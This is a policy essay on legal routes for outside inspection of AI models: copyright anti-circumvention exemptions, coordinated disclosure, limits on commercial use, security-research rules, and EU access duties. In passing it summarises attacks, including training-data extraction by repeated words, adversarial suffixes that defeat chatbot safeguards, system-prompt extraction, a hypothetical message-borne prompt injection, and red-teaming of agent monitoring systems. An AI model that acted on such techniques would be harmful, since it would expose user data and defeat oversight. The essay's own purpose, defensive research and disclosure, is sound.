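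A competitor can also extract much of a model's value without taking any weights. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to copy capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A ban on sending copies wouldn't prevent this. But developers already take this risk with every paying customer, so giving an inspector access adds little risk unless the inspector can see things that customers can't.

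### Outputs and transcripts

A scholar who visits an archive to play a preserved game may publish an article about it, because the archival limits cover the game and not the scholar's notes. A model's outputs are more like the notes, since nobody can run the phone's model by reading its summaries. There is therefore little reason to keep the outputs on the premises.

Some transcripts carry risks because they may contain private messages, instructions for making weapons, or material that a competitor could use for training. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate work, from one model to another. Xint, which described the flaw, said this could make distillation cheaper. An inspector with special access to such traces should therefore be more careful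 with them than with ordinary answers.

The laboratory could sort its transcripts by content. It could publish the summaries of messages it had invented for the test and let other researchers log in to see the summaries of real people's messages. If a model had produced working instructions for a weapon, the laboratory could withhold them and report only how often the model produced such instructions.

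If an inspector withholds too many transcripts, other people can't check how the inspector graded them. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for a European Commission consultation, asks the EU to let researchers publish the datasets they use for text and data mining, so that others can reproduce the results. This goes much further than Perlmutter's rule. The objection that persuaded her would probably apply to films and novels, since a public dataset could replace the originals. It wouldn't apply to a set of phone summaries, because they wouldn't replace the phone.

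### Findings

Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a developer has no copyright in the fact that its model distorts dialect. A paper about the summaries also isn't a substitute for the phone. The market reasons for limiting the sharing of archival copies therefore don't apply to findings.

If a badly drafted exemption confined everything learned from the unlocked model to the laboratory, the model would keep misreading messages from people who write in dialect. The manufacturer's competitors wouldn't know to check their own products, and a consumer agency couldn't act on a report it wasn't allowed to see. The inspection would protect nobody, although protecting people was the reason for allowing the bypass.

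The difficult cases are findings that would help an attacker. Security researchers usually deal with these through coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher tells the developer privately, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. They settle on a waiting period, often 90 days, so that the developer can fix it.
3. The researcher then publishes, leaving out details that are still dangerous.

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever sometimes made it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November.

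Redaction can be narrow. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the size of an internal layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo by querying the model. At OpenAI's request they left that number out of their paper, but they explained their method and gave the sizes for two older OpenAI models, so readers could still judge whether the method worked.

Not every flaw justifies a long wait before publication. Publishing the training-data trick on the first day would have let anyone use it before OpenAI could respond, whereas knowing that a phone summarises dialect badly doesn't help anyone do harm. For a flaw like that, a few days' notice would give the manufacturer time to check the facts and prepare a reply, and a longer delay would mostly leave its customers uninformed.

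The researcher must also be free to publish when the period ends, even if the developer objects. Otherwise a developer could suppress a finding by never fixing the flaw.

### When several developers have the same flaw

Notifying one company may not be enough. Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that strings of odd-looking text they had developed using open-weight models could also get ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude to answer harmful requests. They notified OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

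*FLARE-AI* (2026) describes how hard it is to report "universal flaws", which can affect many systems. Even experienced researchers struggle to find the right channel, because developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The recipients don't normally pass reports on to other affected groups, so the researcher has to do it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it might affect. Under this plan, a researcher who finds one prompt that defeats the safeguards of five chatbots could write one report instead of five, and a coordinator could send it to all five developers and help them agree on a publication date.

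Ordinary software provides a precedent. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long handled flaws that affect several suppliers, and it normally publishes the flaws 45 days after first trying to contact the suppliers.

Coordinating disclosure is harder for AI models in some ways. Suppliers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model and may then find that a reworded prompt still triggers the flaw. Thousands of companies may run the same open-weight model, and the coordinator won't know who most of them are. Telling more of them also makes an early leak more likely. The coordinator would probably have to send the full details only to developers that could fix the flaw, and give everyone else a general warning with advice on filters.

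### A shared test suite

Laboratories that want to compare results should ideally run the same tests. For the phone's model, a shared suite might contain 500 messages in several dialects, a program that grades the summaries, code that records the model's activations, and a program that decrypts the model file.

Under a temporary exemption, the laboratory could write and use the decryption program but couldn't legally give it to anyone else, because these exemptions leave the ban on supplying circumvention tools in place. Bundling the program with the harmless parts wouldn't help, because the statute also covers any "component, or part thereof" that meets the test for a banned tool. The laboratory could publish the test messages, the grading program and the activation code, which don't bypass anything.

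Each of the other laboratories would then have to write its own decryption program. This would waste effort, and the laboratories might get different results if their programs converted the weights slightly differently.

Publishing the program as part of a scholarly or journalistic article might not avoid the ban. In the DVD case of 2000, the court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting a decryption program that it had published on its website with an article. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. Describing the method in plain English would be safer than publishing working code, but the case leaves the boundary unclear for researchers.

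A suite for a hosted chatbot would usually consist only of prompts and grading code. If Perlmutter was right that ordinary prompting isn't circumvention, the supply ban doesn't apply to it. It's less clear whether the ban covers prompts written specifically to extract a system prompt, because NTIA thought using them violated section 1201.

In its letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA warned that an exemption may become a "de facto nullity" if people can't get help from third parties. It asked the Office to explain how far the supply bans prevent such help, but acknowledged that the rulemaking might not be able to solve the problem. Hosted access avoids much of this problem because one university bypasses the lock and the others log in to the unlocked copy, so they don't need their own decryption program.

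### Three universities check one result

Suppose the laboratory publishes its finding about dialect and three other universities want to replicate the inspection. Assume a future exemption allows the original bypass and could permit any of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Unlocked copies | Who can check the result | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send each university a copy | Four | All three, with their own tools and computers | The whole model, from any of four places or on the way |
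| Hosted access at the laboratory | One | Anyone the laboratory approves, using its computers | Results and activations; the model too, if download limits fail |
| Visits to the laboratory | One | Anyone it approves who can afford to travel | Whatever visitors carry out |

If each copy has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking in a year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is 2 percent with one copy and about 8 percent with four. Hosted access is probably somewhat riskier than visits, because the server has to accept connections from outside.

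Sending copies gives the best check because the three universities could find mistakes that no one using the laboratory's server would notice. If the laboratory had damaged the weights while decrypting them, everyone who logged in would study the same damaged model and might confirm a false result.

Each university could partly remedy this by buying the phone, giving it the same 500 messages, and comparing its summaries with those from the hosted copy. If they matched, the hosted copy would probably be sound. The universities wouldn't need to unlock the phone to do this. The comparison would be harder with a frontier model, because the public version may have filters and hidden instructions that the hosted weights lack.

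The laboratory also has an interest in the outcome, since the visitors are testing its paper. It could see which tests they ran and refuse access to a hostile critic. An independent host would be better, and so would a rule that stops the laboratory from turning down qualified researchers because of what they might find.

If the exemption covered the three universities, each could also buy the phone and do its own bypass. There would then be four unlocked copies anyway, and a ban on sending copies would only make the universities repeat the work. They couldn't do their own bypass for most hosted models, because they can't buy a copy.

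### How difficult replication should be

The best argument for strict limits is that a host can't recall a copy the way it can close an account. A careless recipient mainly harms the developer and, if the model is dangerous, the public. Each new recipient also has less at stake than the laboratory that made the original security promises. For a frontier model, these reasons seem strong enough to rule out sending copies between universities, even though that would make replication harder.

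The opposing argument is that hosted access can be slow and expensive. In the U.S. Copyright Office record, John Bell of Dartmouth College describes spending most of a one-year grant building a computing environment that met the exemption's rules, extracting films from discs and organising them. He also said that some projects needed local copies, and the petitioners said powerful computers were difficult to use remotely. Research on a model's internals has the same problem on a larger scale, because someone has to provide specialised chips alongside the weights. If the host can't pay for them, nobody can replicate the work.

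Strict limits also make researchers dependent on the host's goodwill. Under the text-mining exemption, a researcher who moves to another university can continue a project only if the old university keeps the collection online and grants access. A junior researcher who has fallen out with a former supervisor might lose years of work.

Difficult replication can hurt developers too. If the laboratory wrongly accused the phone's manufacturer of mishandling dialect, the manufacturer would want independent researchers to find the mistake, because customers might not believe its own denial.

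For small models, a complete ban on sending copies looks too strict. The encrypted file is already on every phone the manufacturer has sold, and three more unlocked copies in university laboratories would add only a modest risk. Perlmutter refused to allow distribution of films and books partly because the proposal didn't limit the recipients, ban them from passing copies on, or make clear who would be responsible for security. A petition for small AI models could name the universities that would receive copies, forbid them to share the model further, and require each to meet the same security standard as the laboratory. The petitioners would still have to show that such copying is likely to be fair use.

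## Whether the ban on commercial use should carry over

Archives may bypass access controls only "without any purpose of direct or indirect commercial advantage". A university laboratory studying how a phone's AI model summarises messages could probably accept that condition. But many skilled testers of AI systems do this work for a living, and the condition might exclude them even if they don't want to sell a rival product.

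### Whose advantage counts

All three archival exemptions contain the ban on commercial use, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, as in force in July 2026, doesn't define "commercial advantage". The ban's wording comes from section 108(a)(1) of the Copyright Act, which covers copying by libraries.

The two houses of Congress read those words differently when drafting section 108, and a U.S. Copyright Office booklet on library copying reprints both explanations. Suppose a drug company's librarian photocopies one journal article for a company chemist. According to the Senate's 1975 report, section 108 wouldn't cover this, because the chemist would use the article in the company's business. The company would need a licence, unless the copying was fair use.

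The House report of 1976 said that the advantage must come from the "immediate commercial motivation" behind the copying, not from the company's general aim of making a profit. On this reading, the librarian could copy the article for the chemist if the request was isolated, but couldn't sell copies at a profit or copy articles systematically so that the company could cancel its subscriptions. The committee that reconciled the two bills took much the same view.

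The House report also ruled out two ways around the condition. A business couldn't call its collection a library and then sell photocopies from it, and a nonprofit couldn't hire a commercial firm to make copies that would be exempt if the nonprofit made them itself. A university that wanted to pay a specialist to decrypt an AI model might therefore not qualify for the exemption, even though the university had no commercial purpose.

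These reports explain section 108, and no court appears to have decided what the same words mean in a section 1201 exemption. The House reading is probably the best guide, since the Register of Copyrights took several of the archival limits from section 108. But a cautious company lawyer might advise staff to follow the stricter reading.

### Why the condition suits archives

If the archive that holds a novelist's 1988 word processor charges a visiting scholar a few dollars to cover staff time, the fee probably isn't a commercial advantage, because the archive didn't unlock the program to make money. But if the archive sold 500 unlocked copies to collectors, a company planning to reissue the program might lose most of its customers. The ban on commercial use prevents this without anyone having to estimate the lost sales. Archives also give up very little under the ban, since few expect to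 profit from preserved software.

The condition concerns the purpose of the work, and nothing in the rule requires the institution itself to be a nonprofit.

Other exemptions treat commercial use differently. The car exemption doesn't limit it, so mechanics can charge for repairs. The exemption for film clips in noncommercial videos covers paid work if the client's use is noncommercial, so a freelance editor can charge a charity. The text and data mining exemptions cover only nonprofit universities. In 2024 the Register also refused to extend an exemption for online courses to for-profit and unaccredited educators, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Petitioners for AI inspection therefore have several models, and the archival wording is one of the stricter ones.

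### Who tests AI systems, and who pays them

University researchers rely mostly on salaries and grants. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute use public money. Bounty hunters earn a reward for each flaw that meets a programme's rules. Commercial testers include HackerOne and Cranium AI, which both supported the 2024 petition for an AI research exemption.

In the summer of 2025, rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. They did so by agreement, so neither needed legal protection from the other.

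METR, a leading nonprofit evaluator, studies what AI systems can do without human help and whether people could lose control of them. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Most of the rest comes from donors, and in August 2026 METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Some of that money goes on salaries. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete with the developers for staff.

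METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, and depends on the companies for access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When METR released the risk report, it said the companies could decide which nonpublic evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control.

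METR's nonprofit status and refusal of fees don't make it fully independent, because a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse to take part next time. Some evidence suggests that it is still willing to report bad news. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and, with a researcher from Redwood Research, another three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They announced that they had found new vulnerabilities in both.

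### Six inspectors and one phone

Suppose six inspectors each buy the phone and decrypt its model without the manufacturer's permission to find out how it summarises messages. The table applies the House reading of commercial advantage. It leaves out the rule that the user must be a library, archive or museum, which would exclude nearly all of the inspectors.

| Inspector | Reason for decrypting the model | Passes? | Sensible result? |
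|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with a public grant | To publish a paper on dialect | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit with a contract from another phone developer | To carry out the study the developer is paying for | Doubtful | Depends on what the developer receives |
| Auditing firm | To earn a fee from a hospital that may buy the phones | Probably not | No |
| Bounty hunter | To win a reward offered by a consumer group | Probably not | No |
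| Journalist at a for-profit newspaper | To report a story | Probably | Yes |
| Rival laboratory | To improve its own summaries | No | Yes |

The journalist is in the same position as the drug company's chemist. The newspaper hopes to make a profit, but the journalist's immediate reason for decrypting the model is to find out whether it misreports what people write. On the Senate's reading, the journalist would probably fail the noncommercial requirement, which would be a strange result under a law that lists news reporting among the purposes fair use can serve.

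The auditing firm fails because it wouldn't decrypt the model without the fee. Yet it doesn't sell phones or summarising software. If it tells the hospital that the phone garbles patients' messages, the manufacturer may lose a large order, but that loss would come only from the criticism. The bounty hunter's result is odder, because someone who did the same work for free would pass.

The nonprofit's case depends mainly on what it hands over. A report on how the phone handles dialect would give the other developer a criticism of a competitor's product, while a copy of the weights would give it much of the product itself. The archival condition doesn't clearly distinguish these cases, because the contract and fee are the same in both.

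The rival laboratory does not meet the condition as long as it wants to improve its own product. If its safety staff wanted only to find and publish flaws, they might qualify under the House reading, even though the company would benefit from embarrassing a competitor. The condition could then admit a company with strong reason to copy the model while excluding an auditor with no use for it.

### The objection in 2024

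Opponents of the 2024 AI petition raised commercial use as part of their fair use argument. Steven Englund, speaking for Joint Creators, objected that the exemption was "not limited to noncommercial users" and pointed out that several of the witnesses supporting it represented businesses, according to the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). The fair use provision of the U.S. Code (2008) requires courts to consider whether a use is commercial or for nonprofit educational purposes.

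The supporters' answers about commercial use were not entirely consistent. The academics had written that the uses "will be non-commercial". But HackerOne's representative, Ilona Cohen, told the hearing that the company's guides to AI testing drew on its work for customers. The academics' assurance was much more accurate for their own research than for the whole group that would have used the exemption.

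Perlmutter noted the disagreement but still thought the research was probably fair use, and she didn't add a noncommercial condition when she revised the proposed class. This helps paid testers only moderately, because she refused the petition for other reasons and never had to write a final rule. If she had written one, she might have added the condition.

Supreme Court decisions give paid testers some further support. In the 2 Live Crew case, the Court rejected a presumption against commercial uses partly because people in the United States usually do news reporting, criticism and research for profit. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), which Englund cited, the Court weighed the commercial nature of a use against how far its purpose differed from the original's. A competing summariser has the same purpose as a phone's summaries, but an audit has a very different one.

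Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association ACT, asked what would happen if a competitor tested his system for bias, kept what it learned about how the system worked, and used that to train its own model. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council replied that building a commercial product with the results would probably fall outside good-faith research. He distinguished this from academic publishing and the work of a professional researcher.

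Geiger's distinction is more useful than the one between commercial and noncommercial work, because it depends on what the inspector does with the model. But the supporters' draft relied on the word "solely" instead of stating the distinction, so a court would have had to infer it.

### What a ban on commercial use would achieve

A ban would still have some advantages. A rival couldn't easily send its engineers to unlock a model and call them researchers. Without a ban, the manufacturer might have to prove months later that a feature in the rival's phone came from the inspection. A ban would also make an exemption easier to win, since the Register could assume that most users had no product to sell. Petitioners with little evidence might reasonably accept a ban for that reason.

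A ban on commercial use would prevent less copying than it seems to. It would not stop a hobbyist from posting the unlocked weights online for free, which could cost the manufacturer more sales than an auditor who charges $50,000 and deletes the file. Nor would it stop a professor from studying the model under a public grant and joining a competitor the following year. The archival exemptions address free copying with separate limits on distribution, and an AI exemption would need those limits whether or not it excluded paid work.

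A ban on commercial use would hinder inspection much more than preservation. An archive can usually do its work without selling anything, but testing a model's internals takes specialists whom developers also want to hire. A hospital can't generally expect a university group to test a phone for free on the hospital's timetable. If only unpaid work qualified for the exemption, the hospital would have to rely on the manufacturer's own tests or on whatever academics had chosen to study.

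As a compromise based on the rule for film clips, an exemption could depend only on how the client uses the results, regardless of whether the inspector is paid. An auditing firm could then work for a consumer charity, but perhaps not for a private hospital that wanted the results for a purchasing decision. This would improve on the archival rule, but it would still exclude a client who only wanted to avoid a bad product.

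### A rule against building a competing product

Petitioners could replace the commercial ban with a condition aimed at copying, such as a ban on using the unlocked model, or anything copied from it, to develop or improve a product that competes with it. The auditing firm, the bounty hunter and the journalist could comply, but the rival laboratory could do so only if it kept the model away from its own product development.

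The exemption for 3D printers is a partial precedent. Some printers accept only the manufacturer's printing material. Owners may bypass this lock to use another company's material, but not to get at design software, design files or proprietary data. A commercial print shop can rely on the exemption because the limit applies to what the shop takes from the machine.

The wording would have to cover what happens after the bypass. Suppose an auditing firm unlocks the model for a proper purpose in March, and a phone company buys the firm in September. A condition that applied only to the firm's purpose in March wouldn't stop the new owner from using the unlocked copy. The exemption for investigating misuse of open-source software avoids part of this problem by requiring that the copy not be "used or maintained" in a way that facilitates infringement. An AI exemption could use similar words and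 also require the inspector to delete the weights when the study and any agreed period for checking it are over.

"Competing product" would need a narrow definition. A general chatbot can summarise messages, translate them and write replies, so its developer could claim to compete with almost any software that handles text. A professor who trained a small model to detect distorted summaries might then be in breach. The condition should cover reusing the weights or training another model to reproduce the first one's abilities, but not building research tools. It also shouldn't restrict published findings, since another manufacturer could then read the professor's paper and correct the same fault in its own phones.

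A ban on commercial use would be hard to enforce evenly. If a rival built its model from the unlocked weights, the two models' weights might remain similar enough to provide evidence, but it would be much harder to show that an engineer had used a technique remembered from the inspection. Companies considering a merger face the same problem, so they sometimes give confidential information only to a "clean team", whose members stay out of decisions where the information could create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using clean teams for audits. A rival laboratory could do the same, for example by keeping the people who inspect the phone off its own summarising products for a year. The manufacturer would still have to trust the laboratory to follow its own rule, so an exemption might reasonably exclude direct competitors altogether.

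### Funding and conflicts of interest

A rule against competing products protects the developer, but it doesn't help readers judge whether to believe the inspector. If another phone maker paid for the nonprofit's study, readers should know that. They should also know about free tokens and other non-cash benefits. Disclosure takes little effort, and METR already publishes much of this information about itself. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers usually negotiate separate confidential contracts with outside evaluators, and that the public sometimes never learns who the evaluators were.

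The paper would go well beyond disclosure. It recommends that:

- lead auditors hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and other team members disclose theirs;
- payment never depend on the results;
- auditing firms avoid relying heavily on one client, and keep consulting separate from auditing;
- people wait for a cooling-off period before moving between auditors and developers;
- public registers list auditors' affiliations and financial interests.

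Some of these rules would be hard to apply in such a small field. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm with equal income from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent, and eleven to stay below 10 percent. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it. The paper suggests that the limit for AI might have to be higher, or that firms could also take other kinds of clients. It also suggests letting recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts.

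Even an auditing firm that meets every rule may worry about losing its next contract if its report is harsh. The paper therefore calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't make them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

These rules suit auditors who tell the public that a system is safe, but they fit other inspectors less well. A bounty pays only if the hunter finds something, so a strict rule against payment by results would exclude every bounty hunter. Yet that payment creates little danger of a false report, because the manufacturer can send the same message to the phone and see whether it produces the same bad summary. A statement that nobody found any serious flaws is much harder to check, so the stricter rules should apply mainly to people who make such statements.

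Rules about inspectors' financial interests should probably stay out of a section 1201 exemption. Suppose an investor who has bet on a fall in a phone manufacturer's share price pays for an accurate study of its phone. The investor's interest is a good reason to check the work carefully, but the study doesn't replace the phone or copy its software for sale. If the exemption excluded the study because of who paid for it, the Register of Copyrights would be using copyright law to decide whose criticism deserves trust. Those rules belong more naturally in a developer's safe harbour or a system for accrediting auditors, while the exemption could require a simple statement of who paid for the inspection.

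## Closer legal models: security research and duties to admit inspectors

The exemption for good-faith security research lets people bypass access controls on products that are still on sale, and it doesn't prohibit commercial use. Its purpose is to find flaws, which makes it a closer model for AI inspection than the archival exemptions. But like them, it only lifts a ban, so it gives nobody access to a hosted model. European law sometimes requires companies to provide access, and several US proposals would require the largest AI developers to submit to outside testing.

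### How the security exemption grew

The Librarian of Congress first allowed security testing of particular products, copy-protected music CDs in 2006 and computer games in 2010. A much broader exemption in 2015 covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and other land vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using. Researchers had to work in a controlled environment. For everything except voting machines, they also had to wait a year before relying on the exemption, so that other federal agencies could prepare.

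A month before that rule, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A team at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without examining the software. Other researchers later analysed code from the engine computers to show how the cars did it. Inspecting an AI model can require the same two steps, because queries may reveal a problem that researchers can explain only by examining the internals. The case also shows how narrow the word "security" can be, since software that cheats an emissions test is harmful but doesn't let an attacker in.

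In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices, so researchers could also test equipment such as industrial control systems. The new rule also dropped the word "controlled" and required only an environment designed to avoid harm.

Until 2021, a researcher who broke any other law during the work also lost the exemption. A minor breach of a state computer law could lead to a section 1201 claim as well. The 2021 rule replaced this condition with a reminder that other laws still apply. The Justice Department later used a definition of good-faith research much like the exemption's in its policy on hacking charges.

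### The present terms

Suppose a testing firm suspects that a hidden instruction in a text message could make the phone's summarising model send the owner's other messages to a stranger. To find out, the firm wants to decrypt the model. It would have to meet these conditions, which the Federal Register sets out:

- The firm must have acquired the phone lawfully. To test a program on somebody else's computer or network, it needs authorisation from the owner or operator.
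- Its only purpose in accessing the program must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
- It must work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. It could use a phone full of invented messages, for instance, but not a customer's.
- It must use what it learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device, or of the people who use it.
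- It must not use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

These terms do not stop the firm from charging for the work. The archival exemptions in the same regulation expressly forbid commercial advantage, so a court would probably treat the omission of that ban here as deliberate. The word "solely" still rules out some commercial uses. If the firm also decrypted the model to copy its design for its own product, security research would no longer be its only purpose.

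The firm doesn't have to be a library or a university, or keep the phone on its premises, and the phone can still be on sale. The firm could still face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or for breach of contract, and the ban on supplying circumvention services makes it risky to sell the decryption itself.

The exemption appears on the U.S. Copyright Office's list of renewal petitions for the current round. The Register intends to recommend renewal, so the exemption will probably continue until October 2030.

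### The permanent exemption for security testing

Congress put a narrower exemption into the original statute as section 1201(j). It covers accessing a computer, system or network, with the authorisation of its owner or operator, solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The tester must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the CFAA.

A court also has to consider whether the tester used the results only to improve the owner's or operator's security, or shared them directly with the developer. Either counts in the tester's favour. This suits a consultant a bank has hired to test its network much better than a professor who wants to warn the public. The professor might own the phone being tested, and so could authorise the test, but a public warning isn't one of the uses that count in the tester's favour. The section's scope was uncertain enough that researchers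 sought temporary exemptions anyway.

Section 1201(j) has one advantage over the temporary exemption. It lets people make and distribute tools whose only purpose is the security testing it covers, which the temporary exemption can't allow. If two laboratories both met the section's conditions, one could probably give the other its decryption program.

### Hosted systems and harms other than security

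The authorisation requirement does not prevent research on a purchased phone, but it rules out most uninvited research on hosted models, because the provider operates the servers.

The other gap concerns harms such as garbled dialect. The exemption covers only research on security flaws, and these harms probably don't involve one. The exemption mentions "safety" only when describing how researchers must use their results.

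The Justice Department's computer crime section acknowledged this gap in its April 2024 letter to the Copyright Office. It thought the exemption covered many studies of AI models' security and integrity, but perhaps not "research that falls outside of 'security' concerns". Senator Mark Warner suggested adding a few words to the existing exemption to cover "both security and safety flaws or vulnerabilities", where safety included bias and other harmful outputs.

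### The wording adapted in 2024

The supporters of the 2024 AI petition, which the Register refused, proposed a separate exemption, taking most of its text from the security exemption. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers about their August meeting with the Office, contains the full draft. The table shows the main changes from the security exemption.

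| Term | Security exemption | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bypass happens | A device or computer on which the program operates | A device or computer on which an AI system operates |
| What the researcher looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | Bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs |
| What the researcher may do | Test, investigate or correct | Test or investigate |
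| Main use of the results | Security or safety of the class of devices, or of their users | Trustworthiness of the AI system |

The draft kept the requirements for lawful acquisition or authorisation, for an environment that avoids harm, and for preventing infringement, along with the reminder about other laws. It used an existing federal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

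Copying a tested rule was sensible because the supporters could tell the Office that it had already accepted every safeguard. But they also copied the authorisation requirement, so the draft didn't fit the hosted models that most of their evidence concerned.

The last change in the table may also have been a mistake. Suppose a researcher finds that the phone's summaries are dangerously wrong and publishes a warning so that patients stop relying on them. The warning would count under the security wording because it helps the phone's users, but it doesn't obviously make the AI system more trustworthy. A new petition for the phone could restore the missing words.

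### Access to platform data under EU law

Unlike an exemption, a statute can make a company open its systems. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give data to researchers whom a regulator has vetted. The research must help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what the platform is doing about them. Those risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children.

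Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, and for many of the largest platforms that is Ireland's. To qualify, researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university or certain nonprofits;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who is funding the research;
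- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential, and explain how;
- show that they need the data they request, for the period they request;
- promise to publish their results free of charge.

Suppose a psychologist at a Belgian university wants to know whether Instagram's recommendations lead teenagers towards extreme dieting. The process would work roughly like this:

1. She applies through an online portal, either to the Irish coordinator directly or through the Belgian one, which can give an initial opinion.
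2. The Irish coordinator checks her application against the conditions and, if she meets them, sends Instagram's owner, Meta, a reasoned request for the data.
3. Meta has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create significant security risks or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
4. The coordinator decides on the changes within another 15 days, and Meta has to comply.

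Meta can therefore argue about the request but can't veto it. The psychologist doesn't need to have a copy of anything beforehand or bypass an access control. If she stops meeting the conditions, the coordinator can end her access.

The independence requirement is in one way stricter than the archival ban on commercial use, because it concerns the researcher's interests as well as the purpose of the work. A commercial auditing firm would normally fail it. Most journalists would also fail it, because they don't belong to a research organisation. A separate part of Article 40 gives some researchers outside universities access to data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts.

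### Article 40 in practice

The rules for nonpublic data took effect on 29 October 2025, after the European Commission adopted the details in July. They let the coordinator choose a method of access that suits the sensitivity of the data. Meta might have to send the psychologist a file, or she might have to work on a secure system from which she can take only results. Outside scholars work with the University of Rochester's film collection in much the same way as in the second case.

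The coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application. A researcher who applied on the first day might therefore have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and until late March for any data if the platform had asked for changes. That is a long wait for a study of an election, but much shorter than the fourteen months from a section 1201 petition to a rule.

The first major enforcement concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get this data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for example by scraping. The case shows that a regulator can penalise a platform for using its terms to block research. It is much weaker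 evidence of how well the procedure works for nonpublic data, which requires far more cooperation from the platform.

Article 40 covers AI systems only if they are part of a service the Commission has designated as very large. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok, which it treated as a source of risk on the platform. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. The Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service.

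Even for a designated chatbot, the law provides access to "data". That word would easily cover records of how often the chatbot gave dangerous dieting advice. It seems untested whether a researcher could obtain the model's weights or activations, and the provider would have a strong trade secrets argument against disclosing them.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act addresses the models themselves. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations. It can do so if documents and answers from the provider aren't enough to show whether the provider is complying with the Act. It can also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. (The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.)

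The Commission may demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them.

This is the strongest legal route discussed here to a hosted model's internals, but only the Commission can use it. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. A university laboratory can't apply for access the way the psychologist can under the DSA, so it depends on the Commission to appoint it or act on its concerns.

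The Act also generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. A model used only internally may therefore fall outside the Commission's power, depending partly on how the developer uses it.

### The EU code of practice

Providers can show they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

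A company that signs that chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company looked for suitable evaluators early and couldn't find any.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, including its chains of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The evaluators should also get the versions with the fewest safeguards. Ordinary customers rarely get such access, and a promise not to sue wouldn't provide it.

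Under the code, the company also may not retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find, whether through lawsuits or by technical means such as closing their accounts. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

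This is close in substance to the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, with a regulator to check whether companies keep their commitments. But the company still selects the evaluators, using criteria it has to publish. The protection is for those evaluators, so a student who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account probably doesn't get it.

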